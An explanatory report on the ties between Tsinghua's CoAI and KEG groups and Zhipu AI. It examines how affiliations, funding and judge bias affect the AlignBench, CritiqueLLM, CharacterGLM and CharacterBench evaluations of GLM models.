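# Tsinghua's CoAI Group, the Knowledge Engineering Group and Zhipu AI: people, joint research and its use in the GLM models

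## The two Tsinghua groups and the company

The Conversational AI (CoAI) Group and the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) are computer science groups at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Minlie Huang leads CoAI, and KEG is the group of Jie Tang and Juanzi Li. In 2019 members of KEG founded Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM language models and the ChatGLM chat models. Since 2023 people from all three have written papers together on testing chat models and training them to do what users want. The papers mostly use "alignment" to mean doing what users want, which is a separate aim from avoiding harm. Zhipu's own models are among those tested, so how much weight the results deserve depends partly on who did the work, who employed them and who paid for it.

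### Two routes to language models

CoAI studied conversation before it worked on chat models. Huang's CoAI page, *Research Interests*, covers dialogue systems, question answering, text generation and sentiment analysis. One early system, the Emotional Chatting Machine, received press coverage, and Huang describes it as the first work to deal with emotion in large-scale neural dialogue systems. In 2018 a paper on giving such systems common-sense knowledge won one of seven distinguished-paper awards at IJCAI-ECAI, an AI conference that accepted 710 of 3,470 papers. Replies in a conversation rarely have one correct form, so dialogue researchers had to think about how to grade free text long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

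Huang also had corporate partners before the joint papers with Zhipu. He received collaboration awards from Samsung in 2016 and Microsoft Research Asia in 2019. *Minlie Huang* (2025), a profile for the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), names Google, ExxonMobil, Tencent, Sogou and Baidu as other partners.

KEG first worked on organising knowledge. Its best-known product was AMiner, an academic search platform that dates from 2006, the year Tang finished his doctorate in the group. According to Caixin Global, AMiner has more than 30 million users. Around 2020 Tang and his colleagues turned to large language models and developed their own training method, the General Language Model (GLM). They remove stretches of a text and train the model to fill them in word by word. In the 2024 talk *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, Tang credits OpenAI's GPT with generating text freely, Google's BERT with understanding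 it, Google's T5 with turning one text into another, and GLM with all three.

By August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, this work had produced GLM-130B, an openly available model with 130 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). When chatbots became popular, KEG already had its own large model, and CoAI had long experience with conversational systems.

### How Zhipu left KEG

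Zhipu was founded on 11 June 2019, but sources differ on who founded it. Caixin Global names Tang, Zhang Peng and Liu Debing, who met at KEG. Zhang had joined the group after a master's degree in 2005, and Liu came to Tsinghua as a senior engineer in 2013. Caproasia, a financial news site, names the two professors, Tang and Li. China Daily (2026) credits "researchers from Tsinghua University" and calls Tang co-founder and chief scientist. The company says its founding team had six members: Liu, Li, Tang, Xu Bin, Zhang and a Mr Wang.

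Caixin lists the three people in charge of technology, sales and capital, which may explain why it leaves out Li. Her absence obscures the link to KEG, because both of the group's leaders, Tang and Li, took part and held shares from the start. Tang had about 22% of the new company in his own name and Li had 4%, while a partnership that Liu controlled had about 49%.

According to Caixin Global, Zhipu made large language models its main business a year later, after OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020. It joined Wudao 2.0, a project to train a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, then switched to smaller GLM models because training cost too much and took too long. In late 2021 it returned to models with more than 100 billion parameters, which led to GLM-130B, and bought used graphics processors from game developers to save money.

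The spin-out created a separate legal entity, but the research stayed partly in the university. In a 2024 talk, Tang gave his affiliation as KEG and titled his timeline of models "THU & ZhipuAI's GLM". On his last slide, he thanked collaborators at both places and asked job applicants to write to a Zhipu address. It would be hard to separate KEG's work on GLM from the company's based on that talk.

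The United States put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named there, in January 2025. Zhipu took the name Z.ai outside China the same year, according to the Wikipedia article *Z.ai*. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology (stock code 2513, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices*). The law firm Linklaters (2026), which advised on the share offering, reports that the offering raised about HK$4.35 billion and calls it the world's first by a developer of large AI models. TechNode reported on the first day of trading that the shares opened at HK$120, which valued the company at more than HK$52.8 billion.

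The company's value reached HK$1 trillion on 22 June 2026, after the release of GLM-5.2, according to Caixin Global. The company plans a second listing, on Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board, according to headlines collected in Stockopedia's *Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Share News*.

Zhipu's joint papers with CoAI date from an earlier period, when the company had much less money. In 2023 it spent RMB529 million on research and development, more than four times its revenue of about RMB125 million.

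### How developers make and grade a chat model

Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters until it predicts missing or following words well. The resulting base model can continue a passage, but Liu, Lei and colleagues (2024) write in *AlignBench* that such models "can hardly follow instructions". In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example prompts and good responses.

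Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the chat model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In the usual formula, if responses A and B get the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

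In his talk, Tang gave the same order for ChatGLM, starting with GLM-130B as the base model, followed by further training on code, then supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

Developers need a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring method, to find out whether any of this worked. Scoring is simple when each question has one right answer. On C-Eval, a Chinese benchmark of 13,948 exam questions, a model's score is the share it gets right. People can grade responses to more open requests, such as for advice or a short story, but human grading is slow and expensive, and a developer may want to test a new version every week.

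Researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades the answers of other models. In pointwise grading, the judge gives one response a score, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses. Researchers may also show the judge a reference answer that a person has checked. They may ask it for a critique, which is a score or verdict with a written explanation.

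The testers choose the questions, write the grading rules, approve the reference answers, pick the judge and decide which models to test. Any of these choices can favour one company's model, even unintentionally. For example, a model would have an advantage if the questions resembled requests its company already trains on. The links between the testers and Zhipu therefore matter even if every number in the papers is correct.

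### Ties that a reader can check

*CritiqueLLM* (2023) presents a model for judging other models' answers, which Ke, Wen and colleagues tested on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark for chat models.

| | AlignBench, by Liu and colleagues | CritiqueLLM, by Ke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 18 | 12 |
| Authors with a Zhipu affiliation | 11 | 7 |
| Authors with both CoAI and Zhipu affiliations | 3 | 3 |
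| Authors who did the work as Zhipu interns | 6 | 6 |
| Corresponding authors | Yuxiao Dong and Jie Tang (KEG) | Minlie Huang (CoAI) |
| Zhipu's support in the acknowledgements | None | Computing and annotation costs |

CritiqueLLM has twelve authors, eleven of whom also wrote AlignBench. The two papers' corresponding authors come from different groups, but largely the same team wrote both, so agreement between their results should not count as independent confirmation.

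In each case, the three people with both CoAI and Zhipu affiliations are Zhuoer Feng, Bosi Wen and Jiale Cheng, students in Huang's group who did the work during internships at the company. Such internships are common in machine learning, where companies have computing power and user data that universities lack. They also give research a direct route to a developer, since the students who design a test can work alongside the people who train the models. However, a footnote about an internship does not show who chose the research question or whether the company could have held back an unwelcome result.

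Zhipu's payment is clearer in the paper by Ke and colleagues, who list several Chinese state grants and then thank the company "for sponsoring the computation resources and annotation cost". Annotation means people labelling or checking text, so Zhipu paid for some of the human judgement in the project as well as for computing. Ke and colleagues don't say how much it paid.

Liu and colleagues list only public grants and a science prize as funding for AlignBench, but Zhipu presumably also contributed by paying the salaries of the three authors who give the company as their only affiliation.

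Ownership does not appear in either place. Tang lists only KEG as his affiliation on both papers, although he had co-founded Zhipu four years before they first appeared and held a large stake in it. A count of Zhipu affiliations would therefore place him with the university rather than the company. Li helps lead KEG and is also a non-executive director of the company, according to an announcement of 15 June (Knowledge Atlas Technology, 2026). Tang is not among the directors it lists.

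Shortly before the listing, Liu, Tang, Li, Xu Bin and Zhang Peng, who have an agreement to act together, held about 33% of the whole company. This included the shares of the partnership that Liu controls and of two vehicles for employees. For the day of the listing, the Hong Kong financial site etnet shows Li, Xu and Zhang with 123,042,373 shares each, or 54.80%, but all three were reporting one joint holding, and the percentage refers to a single class of shares.

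Huang is not part of that group, and he gives no Zhipu affiliation on either paper. Neither do Pei Ke and Hongning Wang, the other two CoAI authors who were not interns. This is the best evidence in the two papers that CoAI kept some distance from the company. Still, Huang continued to work with Tang. Dblp's page *Minlie Huang* lists a 2025 journal article by the two of them and three others on superalignment, the problem of aligning systems more capable than people. Huang also founded a start-up, Lingxin AI, in 2021, which Zhipu reportedly bought in 2023. Lingxin AI is not named on the first page of either paper.

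## AlignBench and CritiqueLLM: a Chinese test and its automatic judge

Base models and chat models score about the same on Chinese exam tests such as C-Eval. AlignBench was meant to tell them apart better, using 683 open-ended requests in Chinese. Models answer in free text, and OpenAI's GPT-4 grades the answers. KEG led this work, and CoAI then led the training of CritiqueLLM, a model intended to replace GPT-4 as the judge.

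### Where the questions came from

Some of the requests came from users of an online chat service, and researchers wrote others as hard problems. Liu and colleagues identified the service as ChatGLM's in December 2023. They anonymized it in the version for the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, citing review policy, though the phrase "our LLM-based chat service" still appears in an appendix.

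They kept requests that set a clear task and would be difficult for most models. They also required each one to be "safe and insensitive", so AlignBench does not measure safety, such as whether a model would refuse to explain how to build a weapon.

Annotators found it too hard to write a reference answer for each question from scratch, so GPT-4 drafted the answers and the annotators corrected them. About two-thirds of the questions depend on factual knowledge, and for these the annotators had to search the web and record the URL and relevant text of their evidence. To check whether a clarinet and a soprano saxophone are in the same key, for example, they quoted two entries from Baidu's online encyclopedia.

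Some references were still wrong. One gave Japan when the correct answer was India. GPT-4 graded according to that reference, even though it answered India when the researchers asked it the question directly. A wrong reference can therefore make a model a worse judge than it would be with no reference.

Finally, the team removed the easier questions. GPT-3.5-turbo, ChatGLM and Sparkdesk, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, answered every question, and GPT-4 scored the answers. The team then dropped the half of the questions with the highest average scores.

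### From an answer to an overall score

GPT-4 receives the question, the model's answer, a reference answer and a set of grading rules. It writes comments on the answer under several criteria, then gives a score from 1 to 10. The criteria depend on the type of question and include creativity for stories and logical coherence for puzzles.

Under the scoring rules, the reference answer gets an 8. An answer of similar quality gets 7 or 8, a better one gets 9 or 10, and an irrelevant or badly wrong one gets 1 or 2. GPT-4 gave many more 9s and 10s with a more general prompt than with these rules, and more than people tend to give.

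In one puzzle, today would be Friday if yesterday were tomorrow, and the task is to work out what day today is. The reference answer is Wednesday. A model replied that it needed more context, and GPT-4 gave the reply 3 for logical coherence and 1 for each of the other three criteria. GPT-4 then weighed the criteria and chose the overall score itself, which was 2.

A model's final result combines its average scores in eight categories. These are the figures for chatglm-turbo, the best of Zhipu's models in the first published results:

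| Category | Group | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Reasoning | 112 | 4.74 |
| Logical reasoning | Reasoning | 92 | 5.26 |
| Fundamental language ability | Language | 68 | 6.82 |
| Advanced Chinese understanding | Language | 58 | 7.17 |
| Open-ended questions | Language | 38 | 8.16 |
| Writing | Language | 75 | 7.77 |
| Role play | Language | 116 | 7.76 |
| Professional knowledge | Language | 124 | 7.24 |

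The two reasoning categories average 5.00 and the six language categories average 7.49. The overall score, 6.24, is the average of the two, so reasoning counts for half of the score although it accounts for only 30% of the questions.

This choice worked against Zhipu. Chatglm-turbo scored 6.24, just ahead of Baidu's Ernie Bot at 6.14. Counting all eight categories equally would have increased its lead from 0.10 to 0.23, and its lead over GPT-3.5-turbo from 0.16 to 0.42. A team that wanted to favor ChatGLM could easily have picked a formula that gave it a larger lead.

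Two versions of GPT-4 came first and second among the 17 models, with 8.01 and 7.53. Chatglm-turbo was third, the highest of the Chinese models, but it led the fourth model by only a tenth of a point, and I would read little into that. It beat the older GPT-4 on open-ended questions, by 8.16 to 7.42, though that category has only 38 questions. In reasoning it was behind GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored 5.35.

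### Agreement with human graders

To test whether GPT-4 grades as people do, Liu and colleagues used 3,200 answers from eight models to 400 questions. People rated each answer from 1 to 5. GPT-4 then graded the same answers with the new method and with an older prompt translated from the English benchmark MT-Bench.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship. On single questions, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's scores was 0.638 with the new method and 0.618 with the older prompt. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 and people preferred the same answer out of two 75.3% of the time with the new method and 75.1% with the older prompt.

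These gains are small for a much more elaborate procedure. GPT-4 still disagreed with people on about one pair in four, where random guessing would disagree on half. Agreement was lower for writing (69.7%), where the older prompt did slightly better, and for open-ended questions (67.9%). These tasks have no single right answer, and a test like AlignBench is most useful for them.

The new method improved GPT-4's explanations more clearly than its scores, which were hardly more accurate. Annotators preferred the new explanations 217 times and those from the older prompt 155 times, with 94 ties. Better explanations help a developer who wants to know why a model lost points.

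### How CritiqueLLM learned to grade

Relying on GPT-4 as a judge costs money, the service can be unstable, and the developer has to send its data to OpenAI. Ke and colleagues wanted a judge that researchers could run on their own computers. They built the first version of CritiqueLLM, in November 2023, on ChatGLM2 models with 6, 12 and 66 billion parameters, and the final version on ChatGLM3-6B, a Zhipu model with six billion.

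They needed many examples of good critiques. For the first version, they sorted 706 public questions into AlignBench's eight categories and had ChatGPT write about 260,000 more in the same style. After filtering for variety, quality and difficulty, they kept 1,000 questions. Ten models answered them, including two versions of ChatGLM, and GPT-4 wrote the critiques.

GPT-4 critiqued answers well when it had a reference answer. Without one, it gave too many scores near the top or bottom of the scale. Ke and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 critique single answers using a reference, then rewrite those critiques for other uses.

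They wanted to end up with comparisons of two answers that made no mention of a reference, and they used two routes to get there:

- GPT-4 combines the critiques of two answers into a comparison, then removes everything that relies on the reference.
- GPT-4 removes the reference from each critique, then combines the two critiques into a comparison.

Both routes produce a verdict on the same pair of answers. Ke and colleagues dropped the 7.7% of cases where the verdicts contradicted each other. The intermediate steps gave them training examples for grading single answers without a reference and for comparing two answers with a reference.

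The check can miss GPT-4's errors because both routes start from the same critiques. If GPT-4 misjudged an answer at the outset, the two verdicts could agree and both be wrong, and CritiqueLLM would then learn the mistake.

### How well it grades

Ke and colleagues tested CritiqueLLM on AlignBench answers that people had already rated. On individual answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.555 with the human ratings when it was given a reference answer and 0.366 when it was not. GPT-4's correlations were 0.629 and 0.523. The smaller model came fairly close to GPT-4 with a reference but fell well behind when it had to rely on its own knowledge.

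The results look much better when the scores are averaged for each model. In the first version of the paper, the largest CritiqueLLM's average scores for eight models had a correlation of 0.989 with human scores, almost the same as GPT-4's 0.995. But each average covered 250 answers, so many of the judge's random errors cancelled out. The eight models also ranged from GPT-4 to a small Chinese version of Llama, so they were easy to rank.

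When ChatGPT acted as the judge, its correlation with human judgments was only 0.392 on individual answers but 0.909 across the eight models. A judge can therefore be unreliable on any given answer and still tell strong models from weak ones. A high correlation across models is not enough for a developer who wants to compare two similar versions of the same model.

Ke and colleagues also tried using the critiques to improve answers. CritiqueLLM commented on ChatGPT's answers, ChatGPT revised them, and GPT-4 graded both versions. The average score rose from 6.385 to 6.530, but scores fell in logic, mathematics and Chinese understanding. In the first version of the experiment, the logic score dropped from 5.345 to 4.483, and the researchers' review of the errors found misleading comments on ChatGPT's reasoning.

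The overall gain is small, and GPT-4 may not be a neutral grader here. CritiqueLLM was trained on GPT-4's critiques, so its advice could raise the scores GPT-4 gives without making the answers better for users. Human grading of the revised answers would have shown whether they were better.

### Whether the judge favours ChatGLM

Language models tend to give higher scores to answers from models in their own family. Ke and colleagues tested for this bias in the first version of their paper and concluded that both GPT-4 and CritiqueLLM had it.

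All the automatic judges gave higher scores than people did, so the gap between two models is more informative than their scores. People scored GPT-4's answers 1.77 points above the average for three ChatGLM models. This lead grew to 2.14 points when GPT-4 was the judge. It shrank to 1.54 points with the largest version of CritiqueLLM as the judge and 0.84 with the smallest.

Favouritism may not explain all of that. A weak judge often fails to distinguish better answers from worse ones, which also brings the scores closer together. Either way, ChatGLM appears closer to GPT-4 than it does when people judge the answers.

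The AlignBench repository, where Liu and colleagues published scores from both judges, allows a wider comparison. These are nine of the 17 models:

| Model | Developer | Graded by GPT-4 | Graded by CritiqueLLM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | OpenAI | 7.53 | 6.83 | −0.70 |
| chatglm-turbo | Zhipu | 6.24 | 6.36 | +0.12 |
| Ernie Bot | Baidu | 6.14 | 5.91 | −0.23 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | OpenAI | 6.08 | 5.68 | −0.40 |
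| chatglm-pro | Zhipu | 5.83 | 5.73 | −0.10 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | Alibaba | 5.72 | 5.41 | −0.31 |
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | Baichuan | 5.25 | 5.26 | +0.01 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | Zhipu | 4.97 | 5.01 | +0.04 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | Zhipu | 4.48 | 4.57 | +0.09 |

Of the 17 models, the four from Zhipu gained an average of 0.04 points when CritiqueLLM replaced GPT-4 as the judge, while OpenAI's three lost 0.51 and the other ten lost 0.16. Chatglm-turbo's lead over Ernie Bot grew from 0.10 to 0.45, and chatglm-pro overtook GPT-3.5-turbo.

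The pattern fits a judge that favours ChatGLM, but GPT-4's preference for OpenAI's models could explain part of it. That preference would not explain why Zhipu's models also did better than other Chinese companies' models.

### How independent the test was

Zhipu's staff and interns helped write a test that was used to compare Zhipu's models with others. The company also supplied annotators and paid for computing, according to the December 2023 version of the paper, although the 2024 acknowledgements don't mention this.

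The choice of questions is the most serious concern, because Zhipu could train its models on requests like those in the test, while Baidu and Alibaba had only their own users' requests. Liu and colleagues do not say how many of the 683 questions came from the chat service, so it is hard to tell how much this helped ChatGLM.

Other choices made the test harder for Zhipu. The team used three models, including ChatGLM, to identify easy questions, and so threw out many that ChatGLM could answer well. Ernie Bot and Qwen were not used in that step, so questions that only they could answer well were more likely to stay in. The team also used GPT-4 to draft the reference answers and score the models in the main results, which would tend to help OpenAI rather than Zhipu.

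The team published the questions, reference answers, model answers and grading code, so outside researchers can grade everything again with a different judge. That would expose a biased judge, though it would not correct a biased choice of questions. The drawback of publication is that developers can now train on the questions, deliberately or by accident.

The public website was less independent of Zhipu than the paper was. From 12 December 2023, developers could submit a model's answers and have CritiqueLLM score them in about five minutes. Any rival of Zhipu that used the service was therefore scored by a judge that was built from a Zhipu model and had a measured tendency to favour that family. The repository advertised that CritiqueLLM "could recover 95% of GPT-4's evaluation ability", but this figure doesn't show which models' answers it misjudges.

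### Use in 2025 and 2026

In a later version of their paper, Liu and colleagues report that AlignBench had been used by the developers of ChatGLM and of rival models, including Qwen, DeepSeek, Yi, Baichuan and Abab. The rival companies had no reason to help Zhipu, but they had few other Chinese tests of this kind to choose from.

AlignBench was still in use in 2025, when *COIG-P*, a large collection of Chinese preference data, made it the primary benchmark. The paper used GPT-4o as the judge instead of CritiqueLLM, and reran the existing models because scores from different judges are not comparable.

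There is less evidence for 2026. SourcePulse's April summary of the repository, *AlignBench by THUDM*, describes an updated version with corrected references and added sources for factual answers. The standard judge was still GPT-4-0613, a model from June 2023. The repository had received no bug reports or proposed code changes in the previous 30 days.

There is less evidence of CritiqueLLM's use. Researchers who built newer judges in 2025 still listed it among the alternatives, which shows that they knew about it but not that developers were grading models with it.

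## CharacterGLM and Zhipu's purchase of Lingxin AI

CharacterGLM is a family of language models that play characters, such as a historical figure, a classmate or a romantic partner. People from CoAI, Lingxin AI, Zhipu and KEG built it in 2023, bringing CoAI's research on conversation into products that customers could use. Zhipu reportedly bought Lingxin, the start-up of CoAI's leader, Minlie Huang, the same year.

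### From investor to owner

Huang founded Lingxin in late 2021. Zhipu joined its first funding round that year and another in 2023, according to TechNode. On 22 September 2023 the Chinese news site 36Kr reported that Zhipu had bought the whole company. An industry insider valued Lingxin at hundreds of millions of yuan, which would make it a large purchase for Zhipu, whose 2023 revenue was about 125 million yuan.

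The two companies were already working together. In August, Zheng (2023) reported in *聆心智能发布超拟人大模型,使AI兼具“智商”与“情商”* that Lingxin had launched CharacterGLM with Zhipu, using a GLM model as the base and drawing on CoAI's years of work on empathetic conversation. Lingxin was testing AiU, an app in which users create characters and chat with them. Lingxin also had business customers, including a video app that used CharacterGLM to recreate six characters from a popular drama in a group chat that viewers could join.

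Later evidence fits 36Kr's report. When the United States put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, the notice in the Federal Register (2025) also named Beijing Lingxin Intelligent Technology and eight other companies. It gave the same reason for listing all ten, that their AI research advances China's military modernisation, and did not describe Lingxin's work. Lingxin's listed address is on the seventh floor of a Beijing building, and Zhipu is on the tenth floor of the same building. The notice does not state who owns Lingxin, but Report.az's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion in US export control entity* calls it a Zhipu subsidiary that develops AI companions. Zhipu objected that the listing had no factual basis, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*.

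None of these sources covers the price, what Huang received or whether he kept a role. He listed both CoAI and Lingxin as affiliations on the CharacterGLM paper in November 2023, but only CoAI on a related paper in December 2024.

CritiqueLLM first appeared two months after the reported purchase. Huang listed no Zhipu affiliation on that paper, but by then Zhipu had been an investor in his company for about two years and, if 36Kr was right, had just bought it. The missing affiliation is therefore weak evidence that he had no financial tie to Zhipu.

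Affiliations on the CharacterGLM paper differ in other ways from those on the evaluation papers. Jie Tang, who listed only KEG on AlignBench and CritiqueLLM, listed both KEG and Zhipu here. Bosi Wen, a Zhipu intern on the other two papers, listed only CoAI. Seven of the 17 authors were from Lingxin, counting Huang, and three were from Zhipu. The acknowledgements list two Zhipu employees and two KEG members who helped with training and running the models.

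### Writing a character and collecting its conversations

A user creates a character by writing a profile. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *CharacterGLM*, divide its contents into attributes and behaviours. Attributes are facts about the character:

- identity, such as name, age and occupation
- likes and dislikes
- views and values
- past and present experiences
- achievements
- relationships with other people
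- anything else, such as skills

Behaviours cover how the character talks, including catchphrases, dialect and a gentle or cold manner. A general chat model can follow such a profile if the user pastes it into the prompt, but Zhou and colleagues found that it tends to fall out of character in long conversations. They collected conversations from four sources to train a model to stay in character.

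In the first, paid workers talked in pairs. One picked a familiar character, filled in the profile with help from Baidu's encyclopedia or Wikipedia, and played the part. The other played a user or someone the character knew.

For the second set, GPT-4 wrote profiles for both speakers, then a topic and a dialogue. Its Chinese read like formal writing, so workers rewrote it to sound like speech.

For the third, workers copied dialogues from novels and scripts by hand and summarised the two speakers' profiles. Software could not do this reliably because scenes often have more than two speakers and depend on events outside the dialogue.

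For the fourth source, Zhou and colleagues trained a prototype on the first three sets and recruited people to create characters with it and talk to them. When a reply disappointed the recruits, they edited it until it was what they wanted.

The team published 1,034 of the role-players' dialogues, covering 250 characters, with an average of about 16 rounds each.

### Training

Workers turned each profile into a readable description, and Anthropic's Claude 2 produced summaries, paraphrases and versions in other styles. Zhou and colleagues combined each version with the same dialogue, so five versions of a profile would give five training examples. They then used supervised fine-tuning on ChatGLM models with 6, 12 and 66 billion parameters.

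After deployment, the developers added the edited conversations to the training data and trained the model again. They call this "self-refinement", although people supplied the improvements. Unlike RLHF, the method has no reward model, and CharacterGLM learned to imitate the replies that people had approved.

### Two comparisons with GPT-4

Zhou and colleagues first asked ten annotators to make two characters each, talk to every model for at least 20 turns, and then rate each model from 1 to 5. The 66-billion-parameter CharacterGLM scored highest of the 11 main models, at 4.21 overall, ahead of GPT-4 at 4.15. ChatGLM2, Zhipu's general chat model, scored lowest, at 2.64.

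In the second test, two models answered each message and an annotator picked the better reply, which became part of the conversation. This time there were 24 characters, and the conversations were small talk, interviews or love scenes. The table shows how the largest CharacterGLM did against five models, next to their overall ratings from the first test:

| Opponent | Opponent's rating (CharacterGLM-66B: 4.21) | CharacterGLM-66B won | Tied | Lost |
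|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.15 | 44% | 11% | 45% |
| MiniMax | 4.10 | 48% | 7% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.49 | 46% | 11% | 43% |
| CharacterGLM-12B | 3.33 | 59% | 7% | 34% |
| CharacterGLM-6B | 3.08 | 67% | 2% | 31% |

CharacterGLM's average rating was only 0.06 points higher than GPT-4's. With two characters from each of ten annotators, there were only 20 conversations per model. If ratings typically varied by 0.8 points around their average, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.25, four times the lead. There may have been more ratings than the description suggests, since averages such as 4.21 cannot come from 20 whole-number ratings, but even with 40, the lead could easily be due to chance.

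GPT-3.5's results show that the ratings can mislead even when the gap is large. It scored 0.72 points below CharacterGLM in the first test but almost matched it in the second. The two tests used different characters, and in the second each model continued a conversation that its opponent had partly written. That may have helped the GPT models, which often repeated themselves when no other model contributed to the conversation.

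The near tie with GPT-4 also depends on the choice of scenes. CharacterGLM won 55% to 40% in love scenes but lost 43% to 48% in small talk and 35% to 43% in interviews. With fewer love scenes, it would have lost more clearly. Use of the deployed model supplied some of the characters and part of the training data, which may have given CharacterGLM an advantage.

An analysis of individual replies from the first test helps to explain the results. CharacterGLM broke character in 8.0% of its replies, compared with 3.5% for GPT-4, but repeated itself in 5.3%, compared with 17.3% for GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues scored each model by adding up the rates of five kinds of fault, weighted equally, and subtracting the share of replies that moved the conversation forward. CharacterGLM did much better on this score, but a user who cares most about a faithful portrayal could reasonably prefer GPT-4.

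The improvement over ChatGLM2 is more convincing. Even the smallest CharacterGLM, rated 3.08, beat it by 0.44 points, so the character training probably helped. However, Zhou and colleagues list the ChatGLM2 model's size as undisclosed, and a difference in size could explain part of the gap. Size clearly mattered within the CharacterGLM family, where the smallest model scored more than a point below the largest.

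### A safety score of 4.99

The largest CharacterGLM scored 4.99 out of 5 for safety, which meant keeping to ethical standards. GPT-4 scored 5.00, and ChatGLM2 had the lowest score, 4.74. Almost every model scored close to 5, so the safety scores are of little use for ranking them.

The score means that annotators rarely saw an objectionable reply in ordinary role-play. It can't rule out fairly common failures, because a model that failed in one conversation out of ten would still have about a 12% chance of completing 20 conversations without a failure. Annotators also weren't told to provoke the model, as a hostile user might. Twenty turns are too few to show whether someone who talks to a companion every day becomes dependent on it.

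### CharacterBench: a harder test a year later

CoAI and Lingxin studied how models play characters again, this time with researchers from the games company NetEase. *CharacterBench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) contains 22,859 replies from seven models playing 3,956 characters, and people scored each reply. The benchmark covers memory, knowledge, personality, emotion, morality and believability.

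CharacterBench includes questions that bring out a particular trait, because many replies in a normal chat don't show whether a model is portraying its character correctly. For example, the user asks a character from seventeenth-century England about computers, and the character should not know what they are.

To grade new replies cheaply, the team trained a judge, CharacterJudge, on the human scores. Its correlation with human scores was 0.68 in Chinese, against 0.48 for GLM-4, the best of the general models they tried as judges. They used it to grade 18 models. These are some of the scores in Chinese, on a scale up to 5:

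| Model | Average | Human-likeness | Engagement | Morality under hostile questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.82 | 2.95 | 3.34 | 4.88 |
| GLM-4 | 3.71 | 3.29 | 3.40 | 4.83 |
| GPT-4 | 3.69 | 3.21 | 3.32 | 4.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.66 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 4.76 |
| GLM4-9B-Chat | 3.58 | 3.04 | 3.36 | 4.77 |
| CharacterGLM | 3.54 | 2.87 | 3.16 | 4.72 |
| CharacterGLM-6B | 3.21 | 2.70 | 2.95 | 4.58 |

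CharacterGLM now scored below GPT-4 on human-likeness and engagement, the two qualities on which it had the highest ratings in 2023. It also scored below Zhipu's general models, including one with only nine billion parameters. The open 6B version came last of the 18 models. General models had improved so much that a company could often get a better character by giving one a good prompt.

The morality scores come from a pass-or-fail scale, so small differences matter. If a pass counts as 5, CharacterGLM failed about 1.6 times as often as GLM-4, and the 6B version about 2.5 times as often. This test is more informative than the earlier safety rating because the researchers wrote 100 questions in each of nine categories, such as insults, crime and pornography, to provoke bad replies.

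CharacterJudge makes mistakes, especially on human-likeness, where the correlation between its scores and people's was 0.52. It is also built on Alibaba's Qwen2, and a Qwen2 model came second, so its scores may be biased towards Qwen models. Such a bias would not explain why GLM-4 did better than CharacterGLM, since neither is a Qwen model.

Zhou and colleagues had little to gain from these results. They published low scores for both CharacterGLM, which CoAI and Lingxin developed, and NetEase's own character model, which did no better. However, none of the 16 authors lists a Zhipu affiliation, while four list Lingxin, so a reader who looked only for Zhipu's name would miss the company's probable link to the paper.

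Zhou and colleagues also used the benchmark to improve CharacterGLM-6B. Fine-tuning on the best replies made no difference. They then had the model write several replies to each prompt, picked better and worse ones with CharacterJudge, and trained the model to prefer the better ones, a method called direct preference optimisation. In conversations with ten annotators, the resulting model beat the original in 42.2% of turns and lost in 34.3%. The gain is modest, but it was measured by human judgment rather than by CharacterJudge, which had been used to pick the training replies.

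Other researchers know the benchmark: *Character-R1* (2026), a paper on training role-playing models, describes it in detail in an appendix.

### What customers could use

The team released the 6B CharacterGLM for anyone to download and sold access to the two larger versions through an API, which lets a customer's software call a model over the internet. The 6B version was the weakest of the three, so outside researchers could not use it to check the rating that had beaten GPT-4's.

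The API address in the paper is on the domain of AMiner, KEG's academic search platform. Zhipu AI's *Docs Dashboard*, on the same site, describes the site as the platform where Zhipu sells access to its models. Zhipu was therefore already distributing CoAI and Lingxin's work, as well as supplying the base model.

Zhipu has since offered a role-play model under its own name. Its undated product page, *CharGLM-4*, suggests using the model for emotional companionship, game characters and copies of celebrities, and lists a price of 1 yuan per million tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes). The model's name and purpose suggest that it descends from CharacterGLM, but do not show how much of the 2023 data or training it keeps.

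The page also advertises very long memory, although the model can take in only about 8,000 tokens at once, including the profile. In 2023 a Lingxin co-founder told Zheng that CharacterGLM worked around such limits by saving facts from a conversation in a private database. Whether CharGLM-4 does the same is unclear.

Zhipu AI offers a separate model for emotional support, Emohaa, priced at 15 yuan per million tokens. Its training follows Hill's helping-skills theory, an approach to counselling, and it is meant to listen, recognise feelings and help users cope with them. Zhipu warns on the product page that Emohaa cannot replace therapy and advises people with serious problems to see a professional. CharacterGLM's good ratings in love scenes and small talk do not show how Emohaa would respond to someone in a crisis.

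## What CoAI's research contributed to the main GLM models

CoAI's clearest contribution to Zhipu's main models dates from 2024, when Minlie Huang and Hongning Wang co-wrote the paper on how the company trained ChatGLM with human preferences. The evidence is weaker for later models. The GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 reports list both men as advisors, but the GLM-5 report contains no results from the tests that CoAI helped write.

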